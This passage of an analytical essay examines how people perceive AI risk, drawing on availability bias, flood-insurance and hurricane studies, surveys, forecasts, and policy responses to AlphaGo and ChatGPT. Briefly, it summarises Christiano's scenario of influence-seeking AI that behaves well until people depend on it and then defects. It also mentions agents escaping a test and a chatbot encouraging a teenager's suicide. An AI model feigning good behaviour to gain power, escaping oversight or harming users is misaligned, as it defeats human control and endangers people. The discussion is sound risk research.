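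This rising optimism could be a cascade driven by repetition, but the models also improved during those two years, so people could equally have been learning about real progress. A researcher could test this by comparing medical tasks on which the models improved with tasks on which they didn't. If optimism rose just as much for both, a cascade would be the better explanation.

The reply about early specialists also applies to enthusiasm about AI. Some researchers expected great things of language models long before ChatGPT made the models famous, and most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve. As with fear, this supports the specialists' enthusiasm more than that of people who copied them.

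Users also have first-hand evidence of how useful AI is, but not of whether it will cause a catastrophe. Someone can ask a chatbot to explain a medical letter and check the explanation with a doctor. A false belief about that ability should therefore be harder to sustain, although the programmers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed even after weeks of use. Nobody can yet check whether AI will cure most diseases or kill everyone, so cascades are more likely to form around predictions like these than around what a chatbot can do today.

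## AI risks that have no memorable incident

Alarm usually spreads after a specific event, such as the canal overflowing at Love Canal. Some AI risks have no such event. A harm may build so slowly that no single day stands out, as when people gradually stop checking what an AI tells them. Other disasters have never happened, including human extinction, the most extreme danger from AI. People who judge a risk by the examples that come to mind (the availability heuristic) are likely to neglect both kinds.

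### Disasters without precedent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, wrote in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) that people may underestimate the risk of extinction "since, obviously, humanity has never yet encountered an extinction event." A footnote mentions a possible near miss, the eruption of the Toba volcano around 73,000 BCE, which may have left only a few thousand people alive. It happened long before anyone could write it down.

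Yudkowsky drew on flood research, including Kates's finding that managers of flood plains worried only about losses no larger than those they had recently seen. Other researchers found that dams and levees can make this worse. Floods become rarer, so people feel safe and take fewer precautions, and the next big flood does far more damage. Suppose a town floods every five years at a cost of $1 million, or $200,000 a year on average. After it builds a levee, it floods only once in 50 years, but people build so much on the protected land that the flood costs $20 million. The average loss has doubled to $400,000 a year, and most residents have never seen a flood.

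*Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (Arithmetic of Compassion, 2019) quotes the journalist Bryan Walsh's view that people treat threats such as asteroids and deadly new diseases as unreal because nobody has experienced them. But people who have never seen a large asteroid hit the Earth can still look up the odds, because scientists can estimate them from craters. AI has no such record, and the years before it existed provide no evidence about its safety.

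Yudkowsky's claim is a cautious inference, and he cites no experiment in which people estimated the risk of extinction. Availability could also have the opposite effect, because many people can picture an AI catastrophe from films even though nobody remembers a real one.

### Harms that build slowly

A slow loss of human control is harder to film than a sudden one. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a slow loss in his influential *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning works by trying many actions and keeping those that score well, so it is better at achieving goals that are easy to measure. A police force can measure reported crimes more easily than actual ones. If it used a powerful AI to reduce reports, the AI might prevent some crimes, but it might also discourage complaints and hide the force's failures.

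At first, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems grew more complicated, people would need AI's help to do this, and that AI would also pursue something measurable. Meanwhile, many people would be getting richer, so informed people could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano thinks there might never be a moment when most people agreed that something was.

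Christiano also describes a failure that comes suddenly. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well in order to gain it. They might stop behaving well during a war or natural disaster, once people depended on them so much that they could not recover if many systems failed together. Smaller failures could give a warning first. But if developers are good at fixing small failures, he writes, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all." A levee similarly spares a town the small floods that might have warned it of a large one.

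The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that economists have long studied what goes wrong when people hire agents to act for them. They have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else being equal. A twelve-year-old king is not obviously worse off with a more capable adviser. If AI does twice as much for people, they might lose twice as much to its failings and still be better off.

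This is a good reason not to assume that capable AI must serve people badly. But economists' models rarely include an agent much more intelligent than its employer, and all else may not be equal. Hanson himself lists conditions that make agents harder to manage, including actions the employer can't see and agents who coordinate easily. Many copies of one AI, working too fast for anyone to follow, could meet both conditions. Christiano also denied that his scenario requires AI to extract unusually large gains at people's expense, according to *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*

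Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve one decisive event, such as a superintelligent AI taking over. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" path, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock that it could once have survived destroys it. In her example, set in 2040, fake videos have ruined public debate, hackers can get into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust official information riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

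An example with invented numbers shows how modest harms could combine. Suppose society has five independent safeguards against collapse, and each has a 10% chance of failing in a crisis such as a blackout. All five would fail in 1 crisis in 100,000. If years of small harms raised each chance to 50%, all five would fail in 1 crisis in 32. Making each safeguard five times as likely to fail would therefore make collapse about 3,000 times as likely. Survivors would probably remember the blackout better than the years in which the safeguards weakened.

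One objection is that many civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. Her reply explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. She also doesn't estimate how much damage society could take before a collapse became likely, so the hypothesis is hard to test in advance.

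*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no shock triggers it and no AI plots to seize power. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on them. About 60% of American GDP pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so companies have good reason to make what people want. If AI becomes better and cheaper than human workers, companies that keep using people will lose to those that don't. Less money will go to workers, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to voters. Companies can then use their profits to influence politics and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse.

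People could become richer even as workers' share of the economy shrank. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while labor's share falls from 60% to 10%. Workers would earn $100 for every $60 they used to earn. Wages and GDP would both have risen, so nothing in the usual economic news would sound like a disaster.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025) questions whether it would be bad for humans to gradually lose control to AI. If AI shares people's goals, it might make better decisions than selfish or incompetent humans, and refusing to hand over control could be a serious mistake. It also asks why society couldn't deal with the problems as they appeared. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the problems would weaken the institutions people would need to respond. Voters might want to protect human jobs, for example, but by then companies could have gained more influence over the law.

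Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, takes the objection further. He argues that the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but omit feedback that would check it, such as organized opposition. He expects serious social conflict, and thinks the anticipation of powerful AI may be enough to cause it. His criticism is slightly overstated, since Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, though neither account shows that resistance would fail.

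Whether people resist a harm depends partly on whether they notice it, and availability affects what they notice. A gradual harm can still produce memorable examples. Mass unemployment might take decades, but people will remember friends who lost their jobs. A decline in voters' influence over their government might produce no such examples. Jedlička's objection is therefore stronger for jobs than for political influence, unless protests or strikes give people something to remember.

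### What incident databases count

Records of past harm could help people who would otherwise rely on memory. Grey and Segerie (2025) report in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that the AI Incident Database contains more than 1,000 cases in which AI harmed someone or nearly did. These include crashes of self-driving cars, leaks of personal data and biased decisions about hiring or loans. Anyone can submit a case. They also show a yearly count of reported "incidents and controversies", which includes a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering and American prisons' use of AI to monitor inmates' calls. The count can therefore include uses of AI that worked as planned but that people objected to.

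Many cases come from newspapers, so wider coverage can make the total grow faster than the harm. The total also grows when people simply use AI more:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose the number of entries in an incident database rises sixfold because people use AI three times as much and report twice as large a share of the harms. Total harm has tripled, but each use of AI is no more dangerous than before. A burst of publicity can also raise the count by prompting people to look for cases.

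Researchers could partly distinguish a rise in harm from a rise in attention by looking at severe cases. Reporters and police are unlikely to miss a fatal crash, even when public interest in AI is low. If deaths rise as fast as minor complaints, harm is probably increasing, but if only the complaints rise, people may just be reporting problems more often.

Databases also often miss harms that nobody can see in a single case. Suppose a lending program wrongly rejects one extra applicant in every 100. Among a million applicants, 10,000 would be wrongly rejected, but none of them could tell that the program had made a mistake. The harm will enter a database only if someone compares thousands of decisions. A slow loss of human influence would involve no single incident that anyone could report, so a database might have no entries for it even if it were happening.

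### How experts and the public rank the risks

Surveys can cover harms that no database records. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, about developments that AI might bring within ten years. Each person rated 15 of 71 short scenarios. Likelihood scores range from −100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen), and scores for risk to the respondent personally range from −100 (low) to +100 (high).

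| Scenario | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| AI controls what messages we receive | 65 | 52 | 65 | 56 |
| AI destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
| AI leads to personal loneliness | −22 | 26 | 18 | 40 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| AI destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |

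Both groups gave criminal misuse the highest risk rating of all 71 scenarios. The experts thought the destruction of humanity was the least likely scenario, while the public thought it more likely than AI creating many jobs (−31). So the public doesn't seem to have dismissed extinction for lack of a precedent. Films may have made it easy to imagine. But the public's likelihood ratings also varied less than the experts', and people who have no idea how likely something is may choose an answer near the middle.

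The public rated loneliness as much more likely than the experts did, and rated controlling messages as fairly risky. Both harms could build gradually, so people don't necessarily neglect gradual harms when a survey names them, though they might still not think of them unprompted.

The risk ratings are hard to interpret. Both groups rated criminal misuse a greater personal risk than AI destroying humanity, even though extinction would presumably kill them too. They may have lowered their risk ratings for events they thought unlikely, but across the 71 scenarios likelihood and risk were at most weakly related. The experts' ratings are also imprecise, because only about 25 experts rated each scenario, which implies a margin of error of roughly 25 points. The two groups therefore probably differ on how likely extinction is, but may not differ on how much risk it poses.

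### Forecasts of an AI disaster

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, LEAP asked its panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median estimates of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event occurred, it had an even chance of happening by 2035. The superforecasters' answers therefore imply roughly a 35% chance by 2035, about the same as the public's estimate for 2050.

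In the German survey, experts rated AI as less risky on average than the public did. This result and LEAP's can both be right, because the German scenarios ranged from humor to warfare, while LEAP covered one kind of disaster.

The public's 35% also looks low beside the 73% of Americans who told Quinnipiac in September 2026 that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Extinction would be a far worse event than the one LEAP described, so nobody should think it more likely. But people can worry about something they consider improbable. If the two surveys had reached the same people, at least 23% of them would have been concerned about human survival while putting the chance of LEAP's much smaller disaster at 35% or less. This is because at least half gave 35% or less, and only 27% were not concerned. (The surveys sampled different people, and Quinnipiac's followed the alarming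 news of that month.)

Dread may explain the concern better than perceived likelihood does. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same German survey, found no significant relationship between how likely people thought a scenario was and how good or bad they thought it was. A poll that measures only concern may therefore be very weak evidence of what people expect to happen.

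The public may have given a low probability because no well-known AI accident of that size came to mind. LEAP's forecasters most often expected such a disaster to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and people may not picture a power failure when they think of dangerous AI. Another possible explanation, described in Yudkowsky's chapter, is that people underestimate the probability that at least one of several unlikely events will occur. A constant 1.7% chance each year adds up to about 35% by the end of 2050, and 3.9% adds up to about 62%. Someone could believe in the higher yearly risk and still give too low a total. LEAP didn't test either explanation, and the experts may be too pessimistic.

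LEAP also asked about a catastrophe, caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI. Some forecasters gave lower estimates because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first, but Christiano fears that such warnings may never come.

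Both LEAP questions require deaths or damage from an event. If people gradually lost control of their governments and economies but stayed alive and well fed, forecasters who had predicted no catastrophe would be right. Forecasts avoid many of the faults of memory, but these still leave out the harm that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Do dramatic risks crowd out ordinary ones?

The rankings, like Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines, give little support to the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Germans ranked criminal misuse far above the destruction of humanity, and Brauner and colleagues cite an American survey in which people worried more about concrete problems such as job loss than about extinction.

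This question can't be answered from a ranking alone, because nobody knows how highly people would have ranked everyday harms if they had never heard about extinction. The everyday harms at the top are also easy to picture, since most people have received a scam message or know someone who has lost a job. Because of availability, people could be paying more attention to these familiar problems and less to both extinction and the slow loss of influence.

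Dramatic risks could still draw government and foundation money away from ordinary ones. Kasirzadeh argues that experts work on social and existential risks separately and may miss dangers that build up between the two. If she is right, the two kinds of risk are partly a false choice, because protecting people from manipulation and cyberattacks would also make a final collapse less likely. She proposes that separate bodies monitor different parts of society and share what they find, while a central authority oversees the most advanced AI. The central authority would still be needed because stronger banks and more trusted newspapers would do little to stop a superintelligent AI that had already taken control.

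## How precautions rise and fade after disasters

A disaster can make people take a neglected risk seriously, at least for a while. Their actions afterward are stronger evidence of their beliefs than their answers to a pollster, because insurance costs money and driving takes longer than flying. Governments and companies have also recorded these choices for decades, so researchers can see how long a reaction lasts.

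People tend to take more precautions when they feel more at risk. Botzen, Duijndam and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral biases and heuristics in perceptions of COVID‐19 risks and prevention decisions*, surveyed Dutch homeowners in the summer of 2020 and found that how often people took precautions depended more on how they perceived and felt about the risk than on local cases, hospitalizations and deaths. Behavior is still an imperfect measure of felt risk, since someone who fears a flood may be unable to afford insurance.

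### Flood insurance

Standard American home insurance excludes floods, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy through a federal program. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked these policies in 10,841 communities from 1990 to 2007. The program charged nearly the same price before and after a flood. Homeowners could consult flood maps and decades of records, so they had little to learn from one more flood.

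The number of flood insurance policies per person was flat in the years before a flood. It was 8% higher in the year of the flood and 9% higher the year after, then declined steadily. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. When a second flood hit the same community, insurance rose and fell in the same way. Floods with low damage costs had about as much effect as floods with high damage costs.

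After a 9% rise, a town with 100 policies would have 109, so most people without insurance still didn't buy any. Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012) found in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* that in 2008 the program covered fewer than 1% of homes in more than half of American counties.

People also bought insurance after floods elsewhere. The number of policies rose by about 3% in communities that stayed dry but shared a local television market with a flooded one. This increase was a third as large as the one in flooded communities, and it lasted six years. A single market can stretch more than 400 miles, as the one around Minneapolis does. Local stations in markets with a major flood broadcast more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere.

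Within a television market, the effect on viewers did not depend on how far away the flood was or whether the flooded county had a history of floods similar to their own. Both should have mattered if viewers were working out their own risk, which suggests that they were reacting more to the coverage than to what it implied about their homes. But some may have learned only that their home insurance excluded floods, which would be a good reason to buy a policy wherever the flood was.

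### How soon policies lapse

Michel-Kerjan and colleagues tracked individual flood insurance policies, whereas Gallagher could only count the policies in each community. Of the 841,000 policies that began in 2001, 73% were still in force after one year, 49% after two and 20% after eight. Typically, half of new policies lapsed within two to four years. Homeowners in high-risk areas kept their policies no longer than other homeowners.

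In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, the total number of flood insurance policies grew by 14.3%, when growth of 4% or less was normal. People who bought insurance that year gave it up only somewhat sooner than earlier buyers. Of the policies that began in 2006, 48% lasted more than three years, compared with 53% to 57% of those that began between 2003 and 2005.

Resources' *Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance* reports that close to 30% of the policies on single-family homes in 2012 had been in place for more than six years. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but both can be right, because long-lasting policies make up a larger share of the policies in force than of the policies sold. Suppose 100 people buy insurance every year, and half keep it for one year and half for ten. At any time, 36% of the policies in force will be more than six years old.

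### A model of forgetting

Gallagher compared two ways of learning from past floods. With full memory, every past year counts equally. With forgetting, a flood t years ago counts with weight δ^t, where δ is a number below 1:

estimated yearly risk = (weighted floods + α) / (weighted years + α + β)

Here α and β represent people's beliefs before they saw any evidence, as if they had already seen α floods in α + β years. If δ is 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration, a flood nine years ago has a weight of 0.8⁹, or about 0.13. The weights of all the years add up to no more than five (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on), however long the town's records are. Someone who forgets at this rate judges from the equivalent of about five years of evidence, so a new flood always makes a big difference.

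Suppose a town floods once every ten years on average, and four residents estimate the yearly risk:

| Resident | Before the flood | Just after it | After nine dry years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers 50 years of records | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| Forgets, with δ = 0.8 | 10% | 28% | 4% |
| Moved in just before the flood | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Moved in just after the flood | – | 10% | 5% |

(The two newcomers remember everything since they arrived but ignore what came before. They start with α = 1 and β = 9.)

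The resident who forgets overestimates the risk at first and underestimates it from the fifth dry year on. The resident with full memory barely reacts. The newcomer who saw the flood reacts strongly, because one flood is a large part of a short record, and then calms down as the record grows, even without forgetting the flood. The newcomer who missed the flood becomes too relaxed.

The model fitted the insurance data poorly when it assumed that residents gave all past years equal weight, because it predicted too small a jump and too slow a decline. The best-fitting versions always had δ below 1, meaning that residents gave older years less weight. But when Gallagher assumed that residents used only the years since they had moved in, many versions without any forgetting also fitted acceptably. The rise and fall in insurance therefore shows that people neglect old floods, but it doesn't show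 whether they forgot those floods or never knew about them.

The rise in insurance purchases after a flood isn't necessarily an overreaction, even though it fades. Gallagher notes that most researchers think Americans buy too little flood insurance. If they are right, a flood brings some people closer to the right decision for a few years, and the mistake is letting the policy lapse.

### Companies near hurricanes

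Like homeowners, professional managers take precautions after a disaster and then let them lapse. *Do managers overreact to salient risks?* (Dessaint and Matray, 2017) examined companies that were near a hurricane's path but escaped damage. Within a year, these companies held about $15 million more cash on average than they would have otherwise, judging by companies farther away. Within two years, the extra cash was gone. Their official filings also became more likely to mention hurricane risk, and that effect faded too.

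Hurricanes have hit the American mainland at about the same rate since 1850, and a recent one doesn't make another more likely. The companies therefore had little reason to prepare more in the year after a near miss than three years later. If managers had learned about a danger they had overlooked, they should have kept most of the extra cash for much longer.

Dessaint and Matray also argue that $15 million was far too much to hold in reserve. A company in such a place had a 6% to 9% chance of being hit, and a hit cost $14 million on average, so the expected loss was only about $1 million. This comparison probably exaggerates the mistake, because a company still has the cash it saves, and one with only $1 million in reserve would be $13 million short after an average hit. The rapid return to normal is better evidence of a misjudgment than the size of the reserve.

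American companies at risk from earthquakes also built up cash after violent earthquakes in other countries. Local economic disruption might give undamaged companies a good reason to save after a nearby hurricane, but foreign earthquakes could hardly have disrupted these companies' local business.

Companies reacted to the first and second nearby hurricanes but not to the third. They may have learned to judge the risk calmly or stopped paying attention to it. Dessaint and Matray acknowledge that their data can't show whether experienced companies neglect hurricanes in normal times.

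Investment professionals show a similar pattern. *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk* (Alok, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) found that fund managers near a disaster avoided shares in the affected area much more than distant managers did. The difference shrank with time, and the nearby managers didn't seem to have better information.

### Driving after September 11

Some precautions put people in more danger. After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans avoided flying. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), Gigerenzer argued that some of them drove instead, and estimated that this caused 353 extra road deaths in three months, more than the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), he extended the period to a year and raised the estimate to 1,595.

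By Gigerenzer's figures, driving 12 miles is about as dangerous as taking a nonstop flight, so driving 600 miles instead of flying carried about 50 times the risk. Some extra caution was reasonable in late 2001 because nobody knew whether more attacks were coming, but that drive would have been safer only if flying had become more than about 50 times as dangerous.

Other researchers dispute the estimate. *Driving under the influence (of stress)* (Su, Tran and colleagues, 2009) analyzed the same three months and found no significant national rise in driving or road deaths. Gigerenzer had pointed to a 2.9% increase in miles driven, but *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) explains that this was close to the average yearly increase since 1970. Su and colleagues did find more road deaths in the Northeast, where there were also more fatal accidents involving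 drink or drugs. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse, so fear may have caused deaths even without people switching from flying to driving.

Gigerenzer and a colleague replied in 2012 with figures for each state, which Ayton and colleagues summarize. Monthly driving rose by 27.2 miles per person in late 2001, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. It rose most in states with more highway or more cars per person, where driving was an easier substitute for flying. *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) allowed for trends, weather and road conditions and estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, nearly three times Gigerenzer's first figure. Most of this evidence suggests there were some extra deaths, but their number is very uncertain.

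The increase in driving may also have lasted longer than the year Gigerenzer reported. He took a slowdown in growth to 0.5% as a return to normal, but that figure compares each month with the same month a year earlier, when people were already driving more. Growth of 2.8% followed by 0.5% leaves driving about 3.3% above its original level, while two years at the earlier rate of 0.9% would have added only 1.8%. The number of fatal crashes is better evidence of a return to normal, because Gigerenzer compared it with a fixed average from 1996 to 2000.

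Similar attacks elsewhere had different effects, depending partly on the alternatives people had. After terrorists bombed trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they didn't drive more. After the bombings of London's public transport in July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found that journeys on the Underground were 7.1% lower than expected through the following March, while cycling was 10.6% higher. In the second half of 2005, 214 more cyclists than expected were hurt or killed.

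### Why precautions fade

Moving house ends a flood policy regardless of what the owner remembers, but it explains only part of the decline in coverage. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the policies from 2001 lapsed in their first year, while fewer than one in six Americans had moved in the previous year. The typical American had lived in the same home for five or six years, longer than the typical policy lasted.

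Gallagher's evidence on whether moving explains the decline is mixed. After a flood, insurance fell quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed fairly steady in shrinking ones, which had fewer new residents. But counties with many new arrivals didn't react significantly differently from counties with few. On average, 5.5% of residents in Gallagher's data left each year. At that rate, about 60% of those who saw a flood would still be there nine years later, so departures alone can't reduce the effect to nothing. Moving explains even less about the companies near hurricanes, which stayed where they were.

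Some families may also drop flood insurance to save money. The average policy cost $593 a year in 2010, and a family short of cash might replace its car's bald tires instead. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues had no data on household finances, so they couldn't test this. They also note that banks often check for flood insurance when they grant a mortgage but may not check again, which could explain why so many policies lapse after one year.

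Some people may have had good reason to think the risk had fallen, such as a new levee in their town. Such cases were probably too rare to explain the pattern, since the United States built most of its large flood defenses before 1980. Others may have ignored old records because looking them up took effort. That can be a sensible way to save time, but it still leads to a poor estimate of the risk.

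Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found that people with small claims in their first year kept their flood insurance longer than people with no claims that year, while those whose claims exceeded 75% of their coverage limit gave it up sooner. Vivid memories alone can't explain this, because they should have led the people with the worst losses to keep their insurance longest. Some of the worst-hit may have abandoned ruined homes, and others may have believed that after one great flood, another wasn't due for years.

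People don't always discount past events. Gallagher (2014) contrasts floods with a cluster of cancer cases and finds that homeowners' reactions to the cancer cases fitted the full-memory model. The cancer cases all occurred within three years, while the floods were spread over decades. People may therefore combine warnings well when they come close together, but poorly when they come many years apart.

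### Precautions after AI incidents

None of these studies measured precautions after an AI incident or a cyberattack, so they don't show how long such precautions last. They suggest that to find out, researchers would need a precaution that people or companies renew regularly, with records from before the incident. For example, researchers could count how many companies required a person to approve their AI agents' actions in each month before and after OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its agents had escaped a test. Purchases of cyberattack insurance would be harder to interpret, because insurers may raise their prices after a large attack, while the price of flood insurance hardly changed.

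Forgetting can also be more reasonable for AI than for floods. The chance of a flood in a given town stays much the same for decades, but AI changes quickly, so an accident involving an obsolete model may be weak evidence about its successor. A company can sensibly drop a precaution once the developer has repaired the fault, but it is neglectful to drop it while the fault remains just because nothing has gone wrong lately. Researchers could check whether companies with the repaired system relaxed sooner than companies still using the old one.

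If companies treat AI incidents as they treated hurricanes, they may respond to the first near misses and then stop responding. That would weaken the common hope that people will gradually learn to be careful with AI from a series of small accidents.

One remedy is to make precautions outlast the alarm that prompted them. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues propose flood policies that run for several years and stay with the house when its owner moves. The equivalent for AI agents would be a setting that requires human approval until someone turns it off, or a law that stays in force until lawmakers repeal it. But a lasting precaution can preserve an overreaction. Most homeowners in the flood program pay 30% to 40% more than their expected losses, and some who sign up after watching a distant flood on television may not need the insurance.

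## Government action after landmark AI events

A law can stay in force for decades after the alarm that prompted it has faded, so governments' responses to AI events could last much longer than those of homeowners or companies. But a law that follows a famous event is not always a response to it, because officials may already have been drafting it.

### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984. In his theory, problems, proposed solutions and the political mood develop mostly independently. A policy window opens when officials are paying attention to a problem, someone has a solution ready and the politics are favorable. Statistics can draw attention to a problem, but it often also takes a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience.

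Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, narrowed the idea in 1997 so researchers could measure it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Birkland's "potential focusing event" is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or suggests that harm could follow, it affects a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. He calls these events "potential" because nobody can know in advance whether they will change anything. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, Congress ended a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act. School shootings also get intense attention, but they seldom change policy.

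A law can also follow an event without dealing with its causes. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) points out that Congress passed the Patriot Act soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, though the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks did not publish its final report until 2004.

The timing of an event can also mislead people about its effects. Birkland cites research by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who concluded that American nuclear power was practically dead as a civilian option by 1974, before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident that many people believe ended its growth.

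To judge how much an AI event affected government action, it helps to know what officials had already planned, what changed within months of the event, who cited it as a reason to act, and which changes lasted.

### AlphaGo and China's AI plan

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the ancient Chinese board game Go. In May 2017, it beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, in China. On July 20, 2017, China's State Council issued a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017) translates the plan.

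In *AI Superpowers*, the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee calls AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into the space race. He writes that more than 280 million people in China watched the 2016 match and that it set off an "artificial-intelligence fever" overnight. Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017) made the same comparison within days of the release of China's AI plan. The best evidence for the comparison is in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. Ding (2018) reports there that two professors who had advised on the plan also used the phrase, and said that AlphaGo had made officials reconsider their AI strategy at once.

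Ding also lists earlier plans, which make the story less simple:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | China starts "Internet Plus", a program later linked to AI |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Three Chinese agencies release a robotics plan that includes AI |
| 2016 | A government plan for new industries ranks AI 6th among 69 tasks |
| February 2017 | China adds "AI 2.0" to its list of scientific megaprojects |
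| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| June 2017 | The city of Tianjin announces a $5 billion AI fund |
| July 2017 | The State Council issues the national AI plan |

The robotics plan came out within about a month of the first match, so officials had probably started it earlier. The match with Ke Jie came too late to explain much. By then, according to MIT Technology Review's *China’s Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country’s AI Future*, AI was already part of the national innovation strategy, and the government had pledged about $15 billion. The match also left officials less than two months to write a plan that many parts of a large bureaucracy had to agree on.

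The first match could have led the Chinese government to add AI 2.0 to its megaprojects in February 2017. AI was not among the 15 it announced in July 2016, four months after Lee Sedol's defeat. But three reports on AI that the Obama administration released later in 2016 could also have contributed. According to Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race*, they convinced some Chinese policymakers that the United States was far ahead in planning for AI.

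Chinese officials also had reasons unrelated to Go for wanting a plan. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) argue in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* that the science ministry, which was losing influence, drove the plan partly to stay relevant. AlphaGo probably made plans that already existed more urgent and more ambitious.

The Chinese plan then alarmed the United States, where commentators described it as the start of a new Cold War, although Boine notes in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* that the plan never mentioned the United States and that Canada had published a national AI strategy four months earlier. In 2021, a commission set up by Congress complained that the computer's victory at Go had "shocked other nations into action" but not the United States. Lee says most Americans had barely noticed the 2016 match, so we would expect this difference if attention influences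 government action.

### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 doesn't fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well, because it did no obvious harm and OpenAI chose the date. Rauchfleisch and colleagues still treat it as one, because anyone could try ChatGPT on a public website, which made AI tangible. The launch was closer to one of Kingdon's symbols, which he thought mostly reinforce something already under way.

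The European Commission laid the foundations of the European Union's AI Act in a 2020 policy paper, after several scandals over automated decisions. In one, an algorithm led the Dutch tax authority to wrongly accuse thousands of families of benefit fraud. The draft law therefore concentrated on particular uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing.

ChatGPT had no single use, so it didn't fit the draft law. Boine describes how lawmakers, with little time and little evidence of harm, turned to researchers who worried about AI as capable as humans. These researchers had followed OpenAI for years and had a proposal ready for stricter rules on models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The final law sets that threshold at 10²⁵ operations and requires the companies behind such models to assess risks, test for weaknesses and report serious incidents.

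A rule based on computation can miss harm from small models. Boine gives the example of Character.AI, a service that lets people form emotional relationships with chatbots. A 14-year-old died by suicide after one of its characters encouraged the teenager to do so. Such chatbots fall far below the computation threshold and outside the law's list of high-risk uses. This gap is easier to see now than in 2023, but it shows how lawmakers can prepare for the dangers they have just heard about and overlook others.

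In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to collect safety test results for the most powerful models. President Trump revoked it within days of taking office in January 2025. Some of the technical work continued at what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. In Europe, the AI Act remained in force, though the EU later amended parts of it.

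In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied opinion articles about AI in Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onward. Their preliminary findings suggest that academics led the debate and politicians stayed relatively quiet, even after ChatGPT's release.

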